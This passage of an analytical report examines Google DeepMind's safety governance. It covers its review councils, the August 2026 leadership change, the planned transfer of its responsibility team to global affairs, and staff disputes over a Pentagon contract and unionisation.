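| Responsibility and Safety Council | Research, projects and collaborations, against Google's AI Principles | Evaluates and advises | Dragan and colleagues, April 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | Extreme risks from AGI | Recommends safety measures | Dragan and colleagues, April 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | How the company carries out the framework | Reviews periodically | Google DeepMind, version 2.0, February 2025 |
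| Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council | Response plans after a model crosses an alert threshold | Review and approve | Google DeepMind, version 2.0, February 2025 |
| Unnamed cybersecurity experts | Whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the cyber CCL | Determine the result | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 |
| Launch Review forum | New models | Approves releases | Google, progress report, February 2026 |
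| Application launch forums and expert risk reviewers | Applications built on the models | Review launches | Google, progress report, February 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI | Advises Alphabet's board and Google's management | Google, progress report, February 2026 |
| Unnamed "governance function" | Residual risk from models that have reached a TCL or CCL | Must accept the risk before external release and some internal uses | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 |
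| Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Changes to the framework and the company's assessment of it | Review | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 |

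## The August 2026 reorganisation and what it left unclear

On 5 August 2026, about a month before the responsibility team was due to leave Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis stepped down as the laboratory's chief executive and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over leadership of the laboratory as senior vice president. He would oversee Gemini model development, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app, according to staff messages Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the change followed model delays and several prominent departures.

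Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to influence how AGI develops. He would advise Kavukcuoglu and the lab's other leaders, and would keep running Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He can presumably still object to a launch, but the messages give him no formal say over one. A concern about a model that Anca Dragan's managers can't settle would now go to Kavukcuoglu and then to Sundar Pichai.

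Kavukcuoglu was the first author of DeepMind's 2022 account of the AlphaFold review, so he knows the internal review process. Pichai and Hassabis mentioned neither the two review councils nor the responsibility team. Pichai wrote that the laboratory had to "continue to move fast", but chief executives normally tell staff this after model delays, and it doesn't show that safety reviews became weaker.

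### The plan to move the responsibility team

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the news of the team's transfer in late August. The newspaper had seen an internal email and discussions on a staff message board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The team would move to global affairs, the Google division that handles lobbying and public policy, as part of a broader effort to integrate Google DeepMind with the rest of the company.

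The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The risk testing overlaps with the work of Rohin Shah's Risk Assessment team. The two teams may have tested for different things, or King's staff may have supplied specialist tests that Shah's team used in its assessments.

The move's importance depends partly on how the teams shared this work. The laboratory keeps its main check on severe risks if Shah's team can run all the tests that the Frontier Safety Framework requires. If the team relies on King's staff for biology or chemistry, another division would provide part of the evidence on whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level.

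Members of the responsibility team told managers that the move would make them less independent and limit what they could see of the Gemini teams' work, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). They feared they might then not know which research questions to ask. DIGITIMES also reported a worry that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

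Some staff asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the laboratory, and the company refused. A company may refuse such requests simply to keep a team together. But the requests are better evidence of serious concern than message-board complaints, because these employees were willing to change jobs to avoid the move.

Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer. It told the Wall Street Journal that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their ability to "inform safety for our models and products". Working more closely could help these teams share methods and avoid duplicated work, but it wouldn't give a tester access to an unfinished Gemini model, so Google's response didn't address the concern staff had raised.

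Access matters because testers can easily underestimate a model, as Allan Dafoe had pointed out. A team in another division could still test models well if it received them early, with enough computing power and help from the developers. Google promised none of these in its statement and did not say whether the team could publish its findings.

It is less clear whether the move would make the team less independent. Leaving the laboratory would put the team further from the managers who want to release Gemini on time, which could make it easier to report bad results. But global affairs has its own interests. For example, a study showing that chatbots harm some users could be awkward for colleagues trying to persuade legislators that new rules are unnecessary. There is no public evidence that anyone in global affairs has interfered with the team's research, and the staff's fears were about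 what might happen after the move.

### Google's earlier moves

In April 2024 Google had moved people in the opposite direction, when Pichai transferred responsible-AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built". King's staff made a similar argument for staying in 2026. Google did not explain in its public statement about the 2026 move why being near the models had become less important, though it could reasonably have changed its mind as its products and its laboratory became more closely linked.

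Global affairs had also housed an earlier ethics review team, Responsible Innovation, which checked projects against Google's AI Principles until Google broke the team up around the start of 2024. The 2026 plan returned some responsibility work to the division less than three years later. Being in global affairs had given the earlier team little protection from reorganisation, though this doesn't show that reviews there were any worse.

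### What the August announcements did not settle

The accounts of the transfer appeared before it was due to happen, so they show what Google planned, not whether all 90 people moved. They also leave unclear how the team's new managers would divide its work and whether any of its testers would keep a formal role in Gemini launches. The Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, is part of Google DeepMind, so after the transfer the team would be sending its findings to a forum in a different division.

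The reorganisation could affect the leadership of the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). Google DeepMind still listed King and Lila Ibrahim as its co-chairs in March 2026. If King moved with her team and kept that post, someone from global affairs would co-chair the laboratory's main review council. If she gave it up, the company would need a new co-chair or a different arrangement. Neither outcome has been publicly confirmed.

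The other is the council's staff. The Responsible Development and Innovation team, or ReDI, has done much of the preparation for both councils. Given its subject matter, it is probably part of King's organisation, but the accounts of the transfer don't name it. If ReDI moved, both councils would depend on people outside the laboratory for much of their information. If it stayed, they could work much as before, though they might have less help from specialists in psychology or weapons risks.

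In the leadership announcement, Pichai and Hassabis gave no new jobs to Ibrahim, Shane Legg, Dragan or Dafoe. This is only weak evidence that the four kept their old ones, because the announcement covered the most senior changes and named few other people. The wider reorganisation came a month later, and public accounts of it do not establish where any of the four ended up.

Dafoe's position is especially uncertain because the press also reported a transfer of policy staff, which could refer to either of two groups. One is the staff of Owen Larter, who was Google DeepMind's head of policy and public affairs, according to his Lawfare contributor biography, *Owen Larter*, which was online in July 2026. They would be the more obvious match for a division that handles lobbying. The other is Dafoe's Frontier Safety and Governance group, which also advises on regulation but combines this with long-range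 planning and work on severe risks that would be harder to separate from the laboratory.

Moving Dafoe's group would affect safety review more than moving Larter's, because Dafoe may still help direct the tests for dangerous capabilities. No public account of the reorganisation lists his group among those that moved.

### The dispute over military contracts

When Google reorganised the laboratory, some of its employees were already challenging how the company made decisions about ethics. The dispute concerned a contract Google signed in spring 2026 to supply AI to the Pentagon. Google's 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind had ruled out military and intelligence uses of the laboratory's technology, according to a statement by Hassabis that a former employee quoted in Transformer, a publication about AI. Google's AI Principles had also excluded weapons until the company rewrote the principles.

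Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over the contract, wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign it and had largely ignored his warnings. He said the contract had no restrictions on "killer robots or mass AI spying", and that its terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Turner had opposed the deal for some time, so his account is partisan, but he was closer to the internal argument than most outside critics.

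Andreas Kirsch, another Google DeepMind researcher, argued more generally in his 2026 essay *Trust is not Governance* that a company's internal culture cannot replace independent oversight. Turner's account gives this some support, because the assurances he describes gave employees no way to stop the contract. Google says publicly that it is proud to provide AI for national security alongside other companies. Its spokesperson Jenn Crider said that Google remained committed to preventing the use of AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight", as Tech Newsday reported in *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*. That commitment does not rule out autonomous weapons with human oversight, and Google could hold it as a policy without making it a binding term of the contract. Turner's criticism of the contract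 could therefore be correct even if Crider described the policy accurately.

It is also unclear how much the RSC could have done, because its remit covers Google DeepMind's own work and the customer contract was Google's. The council might review how a model was built but have no say over which government department later bought access to it.

Some employees have sought more influence by unionising. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), published on 5 May, described the campaign as an attempt to form the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. Google DeepMind refused to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining over pay, hours and holiday. It offered talks through a public mediation body instead, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

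The talks did not resolve the dispute. On 12 November, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarised a WIRED report.

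By 1 December employees expected to vote soon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the organisers wanted a collective agreement that would let staff refuse some projects for ethical reasons, especially technology that could help armed forces automate killing. It said the union would represent 1,200 employees, while Bot Mutiny gave a figure of roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles.

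A right to refuse would protect individual employees, but it wouldn't amount to a review of the project, since managers could assign the work to someone else. The company would have reason to reconsider only if many people refused, or a few with hard-to-replace skills did.
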